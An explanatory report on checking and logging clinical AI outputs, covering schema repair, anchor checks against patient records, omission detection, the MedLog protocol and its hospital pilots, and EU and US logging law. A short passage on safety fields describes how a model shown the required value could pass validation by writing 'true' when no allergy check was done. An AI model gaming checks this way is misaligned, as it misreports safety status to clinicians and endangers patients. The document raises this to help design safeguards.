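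Hospitals could safely let software repair a clinical output if the repair can't change the output's meaning and the software checks the result again. For example, the software could remove formatting marks or replace "BD" with "BID", since both mean twice a day. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules of this kind in a test of cancer decisions, for example to change the field name "need" to "needs". If a reply still fails, the study's software records whether it was unreadable or was readable but broke the schema.

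Having software cut text to fit a length limit is more dangerous. A comment might end "no follow-up needed unless the patient smokes". If the software cuts it off after "needed", a smoker could miss a scan. Software should never cut clinical text to make it fit. The hospital can raise the limit or have a person shorten the comment instead.

Guessing a missing unit is risky. If a model gives a nodule's size as 1.2 without a unit, it may have copied the number from "1.2 cm" in the report. Software that assumes millimetres would then record a 12 mm nodule as 1.2 mm. The software could look for the unit in the report, but if it can't find one, it should hold the output.

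One output that Shen's loop failed to repair gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, so the total dose depended on the patient's weight and the length of the infusion. The schema allowed only mg, ml, g, mcg and "units". The model could have passed by writing "mg", but the dose would have been badly wrong. For a 70 kg patient, 0.1 mg/kg/hour is 7 mg every hour, not 0.1 mg. Failing repeatedly was better than passing with the wrong dose, and the right fix is to add mg/kg/hour to the schema.

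Shen's schema also requires two safety fields, which record whether someone has checked for allergies and drug interactions, to be "true". If a model writes "false", validation fails and the retry message includes the required value. The model can then pass by changing the word, even if nobody has checked anything. A "false" in a field like this should send the case to a person without a retry.

By default, Pydantic can change an output without reporting an error. It converts some values to the expected type, such as the text "5" to the number 5, which is usually harmless. It also drops fields that the schema doesn't mention. If a model adds a field called "urgent_warning", the output can pass validation and the warning never reaches the clinician. Developers can set Pydantic to reject unknown fields, and probably should for clinical outputs.

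Asking the model to try again is a less predictable form of repair because the model rewrites the whole output. It might shorten a comment as requested but also change a nodule's recorded size from 5 mm to 6 mm. The software can guard against this by comparing the two versions and holding the output if any field that had no error has changed.

### A valid entry can still be false

An output can pass a perfect schema check and still contain false findings. For one document type that Ferguson and colleagues tested, 90% of the outputs were valid, but the content pass rate was only 12.5%. In the cancer test, which used models released up to April 2026, the best model gave fully correct answers to 37.2% of the questions based on treatment guidelines. The software had already repaired minor formatting faults and excluded replies it couldn't score, so formatting doesn't explain the low figure.

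The invented 9 mm nodule would pass every check described here. Software can find that mistake only by comparing the entry with the patient's record.

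## Anchor checks: tying each finding to the patient's record

Symptoms are harder to check against the record than the size of a nodule, because doctors describe symptoms in many ways and may mention one only to note that the patient doesn't have it.

*VERGE* describes a system that reads notes about adults under 50, most of whom are too young for routine colorectal cancer screening. For each note, the system decides whether the patient has any of six warning symptoms (abdominal pain, rectal bleeding, rectal pain, diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss) or a family history of the disease. It must support each "yes" with text from the note.

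### One claim and four agents

The system splits the work among four agents, each a separate step with one job. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the notes. In one example from the paper, a note describes a patient who recently began passing bright red blood after a hard bowel movement. The system has to decide whether the note documents abdominal pain.

1. The Extractor reads the note, answers "yes" and quotes the sentence about the blood. It also records which part of the note the quote came from, who has the symptom, and whether the note affirms or denies it.
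2. The Claim Composer puts the answer into a standard record. It can't see the note, so it can't add evidence or change the answer.
3. The Verifier compares the record with the full note. The quote is genuine, but it describes bleeding and not abdominal pain, so the Verifier sends the claim back with the reason.
4. The Refiner rereads the note, changes the answer to "no" and removes the quote. The Verifier checks the new answer and accepts it.

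The Verifier and Refiner can run for up to five rounds. If the claim is still unresolved, the system keeps the latest answer and flags it for a person.

### Finding the quote in the note

The Verifier compares each quote with the note in six ways. Three look for the same words: an exact match, a match that ignores capitals and spacing, and an unbroken run of at least four words or word pieces. The other three measure similarity. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, BLEU counts the short phrases they share, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings, so "belly pain" can match "abdominal pain".

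The Verifier combines the results to rate grounding as strong, moderate, weak or none. A "yes" passes only if its grounding is strong or moderate. Quotes of five characters or fewer don't count, because a word like "pain" could come from almost any note.

Similarity scores help when a model paraphrases, but they are risky for measurements. For example, "9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" shares seven of its eight words with "5 mm nodule in the right upper lobe". A hospital that checks measurements should require an exact match for numbers, units, and side (left or right).

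### When a genuine quote doesn't support the finding

Each of these invented notes contains the words "rectal bleeding", but none supports the claim that the patient has it now.

| Text in the note | Why it isn't support |
|---|---|
| "Denies rectal bleeding" | The patient doesn't have the symptom |
| "Father had rectal bleeding at 60" | The symptom was a relative's |
| "Rectal bleeding, resolved 2019" | The problem is over |
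| "Return if rectal bleeding occurs" | It hasn't happened |

If the model quotes only "rectal bleeding", the quote matches exactly in all four cases. The Verifier therefore has a second test, for clinical validity, in which the language model reads the full note. It checks that the note affirms the finding, that the finding is current and belongs to this patient, and that the quote directly supports it. For family history, the note must name a biological relative and specify bowel cancer.

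The second test caught many more problems than text matching. Of the 367 claims that the Verifier sent back, 222 failed on clinical validity, while at most 67 had a weak, missing or unfounded quote.

A judge of this kind needs strict instructions. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge can use the original question to work out who the claim is about, but only the quote counts as evidence. If the quote contradicts any part of the claim, the verdict is "contradicted", even if the rest is right. When unsure between two verdicts, the judge chooses the one that gives the claim less credit, so a quarantine using this rule would hold more outputs.

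The judge also has to read the patient's record, not just decide whether the claim sounds plausible. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) trains for this with pairs of examples. Each pair uses the same AI statement and reference text, but one patient's report supports the statement and the other's contradicts it, so a model that ignores the reports can't get both right.

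### Checking a "no"

A "no" usually has no quote to check, so the Verifier searches the note for evidence that the answer should have been "yes". It looks for the symptom's name, synonyms and abbreviations, then discards denials, old problems and mentions that don't confirm the symptom. If any evidence is left, the claim goes to the Refiner.

This search sent back 189 "no" answers, but the system missed about as many real findings afterwards as before. Some of the 189 were probably false alarms. The paper also reports that the Refiner sometimes rejected a bad quote and settled on "no" without looking for a better one.

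The researchers also tried using the model's uncertainty to find missed symptoms. They flagged 571 uncertain "no" answers, of which 53 (9.3%) were wrong, only slightly above the error rate of about 6% among all the system's "no" answers. A further review corrected 5 of the 53 but created 35 new false findings.

### How many errors remained

The test used 4,033 pairs of a note and a finding, from 326 patients at Parkland Health in Dallas. A clinician had labelled each pair, and the finding was present in 702 of them. The table shows approximate counts, calculated from the published rates.

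| | Extractor alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings reported | 495 | 493 |
| False findings reported | 153 | 88 |
| Real findings missed | 207 | 209 |

Precision, the share of reported findings that are real, rose from 0.764 to 0.849. Recall, the share of real findings that the system reports, fell only slightly, from 0.705 to 0.702. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines true and false positives and negatives into one score, rose from 0.681 to 0.730. An MCC of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

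A much simpler program that uses fixed language rules had almost the same precision, 0.846, but a recall of only 0.613, so the advantage of the four-agent system was that it found more of the real symptoms.

Overall, the system's corrections fixed 98 wrong labels and spoiled 35 correct ones. Most of the improvement came from abdominal pain, rectal bleeding and rectal pain. For diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss, where the Extractor already did well, the system fixed 7 labels and spoiled 15. A hospital could test each finding separately and switch off automatic correction where it does more harm than good.

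The full system flagged 61 claims (1.5%) for human review but gave about 297 wrong labels. Even if all 61 flagged claims were mislabelled, about 236 errors, or roughly 6%, would remain among the 3,972 claims that nobody was asked to review. Because one clinician supplied all the reference labels, some of these apparent errors may be the clinician's mistakes. A hospital would need to audit a sample of passed claims to estimate its own error rate.

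### Leaving the loop without passing

The 367 claims that the Verifier sent back ended in four ways:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Settled with a changed label | 80 |
| Settled with the same label | 226 |
| Unsettled after five rounds | 59 |
| Software error | 2 |

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how the 226 claims in the second row were handled. According to one passage, every corrected claim returns to the Verifier, even if its label hasn't changed. According to another, a claim leaves the loop once the Refiner leaves its label unchanged. If the second account is right, the system released claims that had failed a check and never passed one.

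Many of the 226 may have been correct, because the Verifier could have flagged them by mistake or the Refiner could have found a better quote. But the paper doesn't report how many were right, and a model that repeats its answer may still be wrong.

A system that fails closed would hold these claims until they passed. If none of them did, people would review 287 claims, or 7.1% of the total instead of 1.5%. A hospital should find out whether a vendor's software fails closed before it plans staffing around a low review rate. The log should also record "passed on recheck" and "label unchanged" as different outcomes.

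### CLEAR-Med: anchoring a number to a query

When the patient's record is a database table, the anchor for a number can be the query that produced it. CLEAR-Med, which Dehkalani and colleagues built for infant records, writes its queries in SQL, the standard database language, and stores each query and its result with the answer, so anyone can check where a number came from.

Before release, fixed rules check that:

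- the query only reads data and doesn't change it
- the query used the right group of patients and the right columns
- the total behind any percentage isn't missing
- the arithmetic and units are correct, and the values fall within the declared ranges

A second language model, from a different company, then checks the answer against clinical limits that people wrote in advance. If the answer fails, the system tries to repair it once and withholds it if the repair doesn't work.

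Dehkalani and colleagues state the guarantee mathematically. Let *z* be one attempt, including its query, result and draft answer. Cₖ(*z*) = 1 means that the attempt passes check number *k*, and Pₖ(*z*) = 1 means that it really has the property that the check is meant to test. *Y* is the final output, and ⊥ means that the system withheld the answer. Then:

If Cₖ(*z*) = 1 ⇒ Pₖ(*z*) = 1 for every *k*, then *Y* ≠ ⊥ ⇒ Pₖ(*z*) = 1 for every *k*.

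If an answer can pass each check only when it has the property being tested, every released answer has all the tested properties, because the system releases an answer only after it passes every check. This guarantee also assumes that the database runs the query correctly.

Suppose a doctor asks what share of treated infants survived without disability, and the query leaves out infants who missed their follow-up visit. The answer comes from a real query, and its arithmetic, units and range are all fine. But it could be far too high if the sickest infants missed the visit. The guarantee doesn't cover this mistake unless someone has written a check for missing follow-up.

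The checks themselves can also be faulty, as some of the Chinese laboratory group's autoverification rules were.

For errors outside the guarantee, Dehkalani and colleagues break down the risk that the system releases a wrong answer on its first attempt:

Risk = P(draft is wrong) × P(wrong draft passes the fixed checks) × P(second model accepts a wrong draft that passed)

They have measured only the first factor (33.6%) because they have not yet tested the validation stage. If, for illustration, half of the wrong drafts passed the fixed checks and the second model accepted a fifth of those, the risk would be about 3.4%. A repair would add some risk to that.

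The model's drafts were right for all 25 simple counts, but for only 9 of 30 comparisons between groups and 10 of 20 questions with several conditions. These harder questions depend on choosing the right patients, so the check on patient groups probably matters more than the check on arithmetic.

### What an anchor looks like in an image

For a finding on a scan, the anchor can be the part of the image that shows it. Researchers call the task of locating this region visual grounding. *Scaling 3D Visual Grounding in Abdominal CT* (2026) provides a test set of 500 expert-verified cases for this task.

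A program often marks the region with a box. *RadSight* (2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray showing a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The correct box covers about 2% of the image. One model, Hulu-Med, drew a box covering 32%. That box includes the pneumothorax, but a radiologist would still have to search about a third of the image to find it.

A common way to score a box is to divide the area where it overlaps the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. A perfect match scores 1. Hulu-Med's box scores 0.06, and the RadSight model's scores 0.83.

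In daily use, there is no correct box to compare with, so a hospital would need a second program that looks for the finding independently, or a person who looks at the marked region. *CheXPoT* (2026) tests an automatic version. After a language model writes a chest X-ray report, the software checks whether the image supports the findings and then revises the report. This improved accuracy for several findings, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. A hospital that used such a tool should also keep the original report, as with any automatic repair.

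A report can also be right about a finding but wrong about its location. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) therefore scores the sentence and the location separately. A quarantine log could do the same, since a pneumothorax marked on the wrong side needs a different correction from an invented one.

An anchor can also be a stored measurement. In *Evidence-Bound Reasoning*, Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova (2026) give each measurement of a brain tumour an ID number, linked to the patient, the type of MRI scan and the part of the tumour. Each statement about the tumour must cite one of these numbers, and fixed rules compare the statement with the stored record. In 6,620 test claims, most with deliberate errors, the rules identified every error and raised no false alarms. Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova designed both the errors and the rules, so the result shows mainly that the software works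 as intended.

A simulated prediction about the tumour's genetics was then made steadily worse until it was no better than chance, and the rules still checked every claim correctly. If a model gives a 62% probability and the report contains the same figure, the statement passes, even if the model's probabilities are worthless. Anchor checks therefore can't replace a test of whether the predictions are accurate.

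A claim of "high intensity" could match its stored record and still mean little at another hospital, because the limits that define "high" can depend on which patients were used to set them. Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova defined "high" and "low" using patients from one centre, then recalculated the limits for patients from other hospitals. The two sets of limits typically gave the same description for 92% of patients for measurements of shape, but for only 25% of patients for image brightness.

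### Anchors can't show what is missing

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured how often GPT-4 invented or left out information in clinical notes. The model wrote 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

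| | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences reviewed | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

One percentage is a share of note sentences and the other a share of transcript sentences, so they aren't directly comparable. The counts are easier to compare. An average note had 0.4 invented sentences and 3.8 omissions. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that invented sentences were more likely to be major errors (44%) than omissions were (17%). But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for more than three times as many major errors.

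The rates may not apply to current products. The model dates from 2023, and some set-ups were much worse than others. In one series of tests, better instructions cut major omissions from 61 to none across 25 notes. All the researchers also worked for Tortus AI, the company whose prompts they were improving.

An anchor check could catch many of the invented sentences, but none of the omissions. Suppose a patient mentions chest pain and a penicillin allergy, and the note records only the chest pain. The check finds the chest pain in the transcript and passes the note. An empty note would also pass, because it contains no claims to check.

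The colorectal cancer system partly avoids this problem because it has to answer seven fixed questions. If it misses rectal bleeding, it answers "no", and software can check that answer. A hospital could use the same approach for a short list of essential items, such as allergies, current medicines and planned follow-up, but the list can't cover everything that might matter in a free-text summary.

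Asking a second language model whether anything is missing doesn't work well either. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of notes, each with one accurate note and one that contained a single error. They measured how often a model gave the flawed note a lower score; guessing would score 0.5. Across eight versions of the check, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

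The software performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of accurate notes. Another detected 36.9% but raised false alarms on 6.2% of accurate notes. Both missed most of the notes with omissions, and had particular trouble when a fact was missing from its proper section but appeared elsewhere in the note. The lead author works for Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools.

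Listing the facts first may be more useful for checking a note than for writing one. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list the facts before writing its notes, the notes had 47 major omissions and 25 major fabrications, compared with 24 and 4 in one of their other set-ups.

When a hospital record has hundreds of sentences, the software also has to decide which facts are important enough to include. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 past hospital admissions to predict which sentences doctors would include in a summary. For a new AI summary, the model picks the 100 most important sentences from the record, and a language model checks whether the summary covers them. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

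Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, and both confirmed an average of 2.8. Nobody reviewed the full records, so the number of omissions the software missed is unknown.

In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians agreed on at least one important omission. A hospital that quarantined every summary with such an omission would hold nearly all of them. A more practical approach would be to show the suspected omissions to the clinician who signs the summary, and to quarantine only summaries that omit an item on the essential list, such as a drug allergy.

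## MedLog: recording each use of a clinical AI system

A hospital that holds some AI outputs and releases the rest can compare the two groups only if it records both. Hospital record systems log who opened a patient's file and when, but usually not which AI model ran, what it received or what it produced.

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a protocol called MedLog to fill this gap. They modelled it on syslog, which computers and network devices use to report events to a central server. Under MedLog, software creates one record each time a model runs, whether the request came from a doctor, a scheduled job or another AI program.

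### The nine fields

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Header | An ID for the event, timestamps, the server and the MedLog version |
| Model | The model and its exact version |
| User | The person or program that called the model |
| Target | The patient, insurance claim or other subject of the output |
| Inputs | The data or prompt the model received, or a pointer to it |
| Artifacts | Intermediate material, such as retrieved passages, reasoning text and confidence scores |
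| Outputs | What the model produced for a patient or clinician to see |
| Outcomes | What happened afterwards, such as a treatment or a diagnosis |
| Feedback | Ratings or comments from users |

Some fields can stay empty, and a clinic with few resources could start with just the header, model and outputs. The protocol is still at an early stage. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, the technical description for programmers, is version 0.0.1 and uses "metadata" where the paper uses "header".

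One task can produce several records. In the example of the invented 9 mm nodule, the software called the model twice, so MedLog would create two records and link them with a shared run ID. Anyone investigating the case could then see both attempts. AI agents can make many calls for a single request, and Noori and colleagues leave demonstrating how MedLog would record these to future work.

### Why the first message comes before the answer

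MedLog builds each record from several messages so that a call that crashes still leaves a trace, which it wouldn't if the software logged only finished outputs. The software sends the header, model, user, target and inputs when the call starts, the outputs when the model finishes, and the outcomes and feedback whenever they become available. If the model crashes, the record's outputs field stays empty.

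This could have helped with the unanalysed scans in Salzburg. A simple program could search the log every few minutes for calls without an output and alert a radiologist. It would miss scans that never reached the AI, because no call would have started. The hospital would therefore still need to count the day's scans.

Noori and colleagues don't report how many calls failed in their pilots, so they have not shown how well this works in practice.

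They also recommend that logging never delay a model or an alert. The software can send its messages in the background and store them locally if the network is down. That is sensible for an output that has passed its checks. But if the software holds an output and then loses the message about it, nobody will know that a patient is waiting. The software should confirm that the quarantine record has been saved before it treats a held output as dealt with.

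### What four pilots found

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog with four AI systems.

| Location | What the AI does | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Predicts organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicts worsening tetanus | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answers questions for sepsis quality reports | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

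The model in Bern, called BEACON, updates its predictions every five minutes, so the average patient generated more than 1,000 records. Doctors had noticed frequent alarms just after admission. In the records, 16.5% of all alarms did come in the first hour, although the average patient's records covered more than three days. Patients who later developed organ failure had about the same alarm rate in that hour as those who stayed stable, so the early alarms did little to distinguish the two groups.

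The team then introduced a rule that withholds first-hour alarms from doctors. This is a form of quarantine, and its risk is that doctors will no longer get an alert if a patient deteriorates 40 minutes after admission. If the software still logs the withheld alarms, the hospital can check how often that happens.

The records also revealed a problem that doctors at the bedside could not see. BEACON uses the level of lactate in the blood, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, and the model had apparently learned to treat a recent test as a sign of danger. A doctor might therefore find a falling score reassuring when it meant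 only that nobody had tested the patient's blood for a while.

Earlier tests of the model found only a minor effect of this kind, but they excluded periods with missing measurements, when the problem is worst.

A schema check would pass a risk of 0.01, and an anchor check would find the old lactate value in the patient's record. To catch this error, a hospital would need a rule about the age of the data, such as holding any score based on a lactate test more than 12 hours old. The hospital would have to choose the limit from its own records.

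Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted some of those tests, or the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. If the alarms did prompt tests, the model was changing the data its next predictions depended on.

In Ho Chi Minh City, a model analyses pulse signals from a wearable sensor. Its alerts remained frequent while patients were recovering, possibly because most of its tetanus training data came from the first five days in hospital. A doctor who wasn't treating the patients reviewed the alerts. For one patient, the doctor dismissed five alerts or marked them as uncertain, but the disease reached its most severe grade within six hours of each one. The researchers could discover this only because the records included both the alerts and the doctor's responses.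 A quarantine should likewise keep the original output after someone rejects it, in case the rejection was wrong.

This pilot created a record only when the model's predicted probability exceeded 50%, so the log alone can't show how often the model missed a deterioration.

In San Diego, a language model helps complete a report on sepsis care that normally requires a 63-step manual review. The software runs the model seven times for each question and uses the most common answer. Noori and colleagues compared the seven answers in pairs and found that 95.4% of pairs matched on average. If six answers agree and one differs, only 15 of the 21 pairs match (71%), so all seven answers were usually the same.

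The model was less consistent on questions that required judgement. When asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital, it gave conflicting answers at least once for 36.6% of patients. This would not have been visible in a log that kept only the final answer. A hospital could quarantine answers on which the votes are split, but this would not catch a mistake that the model makes all seven times.

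The New York model predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Noori and colleagues measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen missed appointment than to a randomly chosen kept one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the model's was 0.646. During severe weather, its AUROC fell by as much as 0.084, to about 0.56, and the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.46 percentage points from its usual 18.8%.

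MedLog doesn't record the weather, so the researchers matched the dates in the log with an archive from the US National Weather Service. This meant that nobody had to predict, when the logging began, that weather would matter.

They also found that patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, although the model predicted only 31.7%. Evening appointments made up 2,122 of the 2.9 million records, so this large error had almost no effect on the overall figures. A hospital has to break its results down by clinic, time of day and patient group to find such errors.

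### How a new test kit changed a model's data

Noori and colleagues also describe a case at Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organisation. Clalit uses a model to predict which patients with chronic conditions are likely to be admitted to hospital in the next year, so that nurses can contact those at highest risk first. The model uses 48 pieces of information about each patient, including the latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood.

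In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new LDH test kit, which gave a different range of results. The model kept running normally. In mid-2023, Clalit's own monitoring system, which tracks the model's inputs, detected a shift in the LDH values, and an investigation traced it to the kit. The values kept moving away from the original pattern for 18 months, probably because each patient's old result stayed in use until their next test.

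To measure the effect, the researchers ran the model on past data with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the predicted risk differed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 percentage point for about 1%. These differences are small and probably changed the care of few patients. The effect could have been much larger if the model had relied more on LDH.

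A quarantine would probably have missed this quiet drift. Every LDH value was a genuine result from the patient's record, so it would have passed both a schema check and an anchor check. Clalit found the problem by comparing current inputs with those from the model's training period, which is possible only if the old inputs, or at least a summary of them, have been kept.

### What a quarantine record needs

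MedLog's nine fields describe what the model did. For a held output, the hospital also needs to record what its software and staff did:

- **The check and its version.** If a hospital loosens a check, its quarantine rate will fall even if the outputs are no better. The record should also distinguish a check that failed from one that could not run.
- **The raw output.** MedLog's outputs field is for material that patients or clinicians see, and a held output may never reach them. It could go in the artifacts field, but that field is optional.
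- **The reason for the hold**, including any second error hidden behind the first.
- **The time held**, with the start and end.
- **The person responsible**, by name, because everyone in a team can assume that someone else has taken the case.
- **The disposition**, and who decided it.
- **The time when someone first looked at the patient's case.** A person can reject a bad output in seconds without opening the scan.

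The following record is based on the nodule example and uses invented data. The first nine rows are MedLog's fields, and the rest are added for the quarantine.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Event 4471-2, run 4471; call started 14 May 2026, 10:02 |
| Model | Follow-up extractor, version 3.2 |
| User | Follow-up list software, automatic job |
| Target | Patient P-88213 |
| Inputs | CT report R-55120, version 1; prompt version 12 |
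| Artifacts | First attempt: see event 4471-1 |
| Outputs | None released |
| Outcomes | Nodule measured at 5 mm on the scan |
| Feedback | "The report doesn't give a size." |
| Check | Anchor check for sizes, version 2.4: ran and failed |
| Raw output | "lung nodule, 9 mm, follow-up in three months" |
| Reason | No 9 mm measurement in the report; same failure on the first attempt |
| Time held | 10:02 to 14:41 (4 hours 39 minutes) |
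| Person responsible | Dr A. Example, duty radiologist, from 10:03 |
| Case first opened | 14:35 |
| Disposition | Corrected by Dr Example, 14:41 |

If Dr Example had rejected the output at 10:10 without opening the scan, the quarantine event would appear to have closed after eight minutes, which would look excellent on a performance report. Only the blank "case first opened" row would show that the patient was still waiting.

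Noori and colleagues warn that people judged on figures from a log may improve the figures without improving care, for example by narrowing the definition of an adverse event. They recommend that hospitals decide in advance how they will analyse the records.

### Retention, privacy and tampering

Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog could generate gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital each day. To save space, they suggest that hospitals keep full details of every call only during a pilot and after a major update. At other times, hospitals could keep full details only for a sample of calls or for those that seem risky, and delete details sooner than summaries.

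If a hospital keeps details only for calls that seem risky, it will have little information about ordinary cases, where a slow decline in performance might first appear. A hospital with a quarantine could keep a short record of every call to calculate the quarantine rate. It could also keep full details of every held output and of a random selection of released outputs for reviewers to audit.

The log will contain sensitive information about patients and how individual clinicians work. Noori and colleagues recommend encryption, limits on who can read the log, and a record of who has read it. They also suggest storing pointers to clinical information instead of copies, so that a stolen log would reveal less.

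Pointers create two difficulties for a quarantine. A held output has never entered the patient's record, so a pointer can't refer to it there, and the hospital has to keep it in a separate secure store. The source document can also change after the model reads it. If the radiologist measures the nodule and adds "5 mm" to the CT report, someone who follows the pointer a month later will see a size and may wonder why the MedLog record says otherwise. The pointer therefore has to identify the version the model read, for example by including a hash, a short code calculated from the document's contents. If the document changes, its hash no longer matches.

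MedLog uses a write-only connection to protect the log from tampering. AI software can send messages to the log but can't read it, and it adds later information as a new message linked to the first. An administrator with direct access to the storage could still edit or delete a record. A hospital could make such changes detectable by including in each entry a hash of the previous one, because an altered entry would no longer match the hash stored in the next. The hospital could also give a copy of the log to a separate team, so that no single person controls both versions.

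None of this covers AI that staff use without the hospital's knowledge, such as a chatbot on a personal phone.

### Data standards that could carry the record

Hospitals could use existing formats for most of this information. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a widely used standard for exchanging health data, includes a record type called AuditEvent, which describes who did what, when, and to which data. Noori and colleagues suggest linking MedLog records to AuditEvent and to FHIR's records for patients and practitioners.

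They also recommend two general-purpose standards. W3C PROV describes where information came from, such as which model produced an output and during which call. OpenTelemetry collects event data from different programs and sends it to a central store.

These standards can represent the basic facts of a quarantine event, but they have no built-in fields for a clinical disposition or the time someone first opened the case. Hospitals would have to add those themselves, and if each did so differently, their quarantine rates would be hard to compare.

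### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include most AI-enabled medical devices, because most need approval from an outside body before sale. The rules may not cover some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves, or software that isn't a medical device, which could include a model that predicts missed appointments.

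Three articles of the Act deal with logs:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system performs.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for the deployer, such as a hospital. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists duties to monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend its use and tell the authorities if it may present a risk.

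The Act sets few requirements for what a medical log must contain. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A hospital could comply with Article 12 without recording why it held an output, who dealt with it or how long the patient waited.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because many serious failures come from confusion over responsibility or from poor oversight. The privacy organisation IAPP similarly warns in relation to Article 26 that an organisation chart does not prove that anyone oversees a system. It says a hospital would need to show who the named reviewer is, what that person can decide, what triggers a review and where difficult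 cases go.

Six months is also a short time for detecting drift. Clalit compared its 2023 data with data from 2018, which it could not have done if it had deleted everything after six months. Data protection law may limit how long a hospital can keep identifiable records, but the hospital could keep anonymous summaries of the inputs for longer.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. But if such a system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, which could affect public hospitals.

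The rules may change again before then. As Taylor Wessing explains, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 that medical device law become the main set of rules for these products, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

### The HIPAA audit-control rule in the United States

A US security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires organisations to have ways to "record and examine activity" in any system that contains or uses electronic health information. The rule covers AI systems that handle this information, though it isn't specific to AI.

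Aptible, a technology vendor, interprets this to mean that a hospital using a language model should log the prompts, responses, times, users and model. The rule does not mention any of these items or require a particular log format or automatic alerts for unusual activity.

The rule concerns the security of patient information, so it doesn't require a hospital to check whether an AI output was correct or to record what happened to an output it quarantined. Aptible points out that HIPAA also doesn't specify what an organisation should do when logging fails.

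## Breast-screening AI in London: unprocessable cases and a shifted recall rate

In the winter of 2023–24, two breast-screening services in London ran an AI system alongside their usual human readers for about two months. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe what happened at the services' 12 sites in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The AI ran silently, meaning it scored the X-rays but the scores did not affect any woman's care. Google developed the system and calls it experimental in *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*.

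Screening programmes elsewhere already rely on such software. BreastScreen NSW in Australia plans to have it replace one of two readers for all first-time screens, according to *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026). In live use, the problems that came up in London would affect patients.

### Two readers and a threshold

The NHS invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. The standard set has four X-rays, two of each breast. In double reading, two people examine the set and each decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, other readers decide, which is called arbitration. Some services send every proposed recall to arbitration, even when both readers agree.

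The AI gives each case a score for how suspicious the X-rays look. If the score reaches a set threshold, called the operating point, the AI's decision is "recall". A lower threshold catches more cancers but recalls more healthy women.

Kelly and colleagues tested the AI as a possible replacement for the second reader. In that role, it couldn't recall a woman by itself. If the AI flagged a case for recall and the first reader disagreed, the case would go to arbitration.

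### Cases the AI could not read

The two services screened 10,878 cases during the study, and 9,266 entered the analysis. The other 1,612 (14.8%) failed automatic eligibility checks or fell outside the study's criteria. Some of these women had breast implants or were in a separate programme for people at high risk. Some cases had a missing or extra X-ray, an invalid image file, or images so poor that the first reader had asked for new ones.

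Google designed the AI for four standard images of breasts without implants, so most of the unprocessable cases are not faults in the AI. The software in effect runs a schema check on the input and fails closed by giving no result. Each woman whose images it can't process still needs two human readers.

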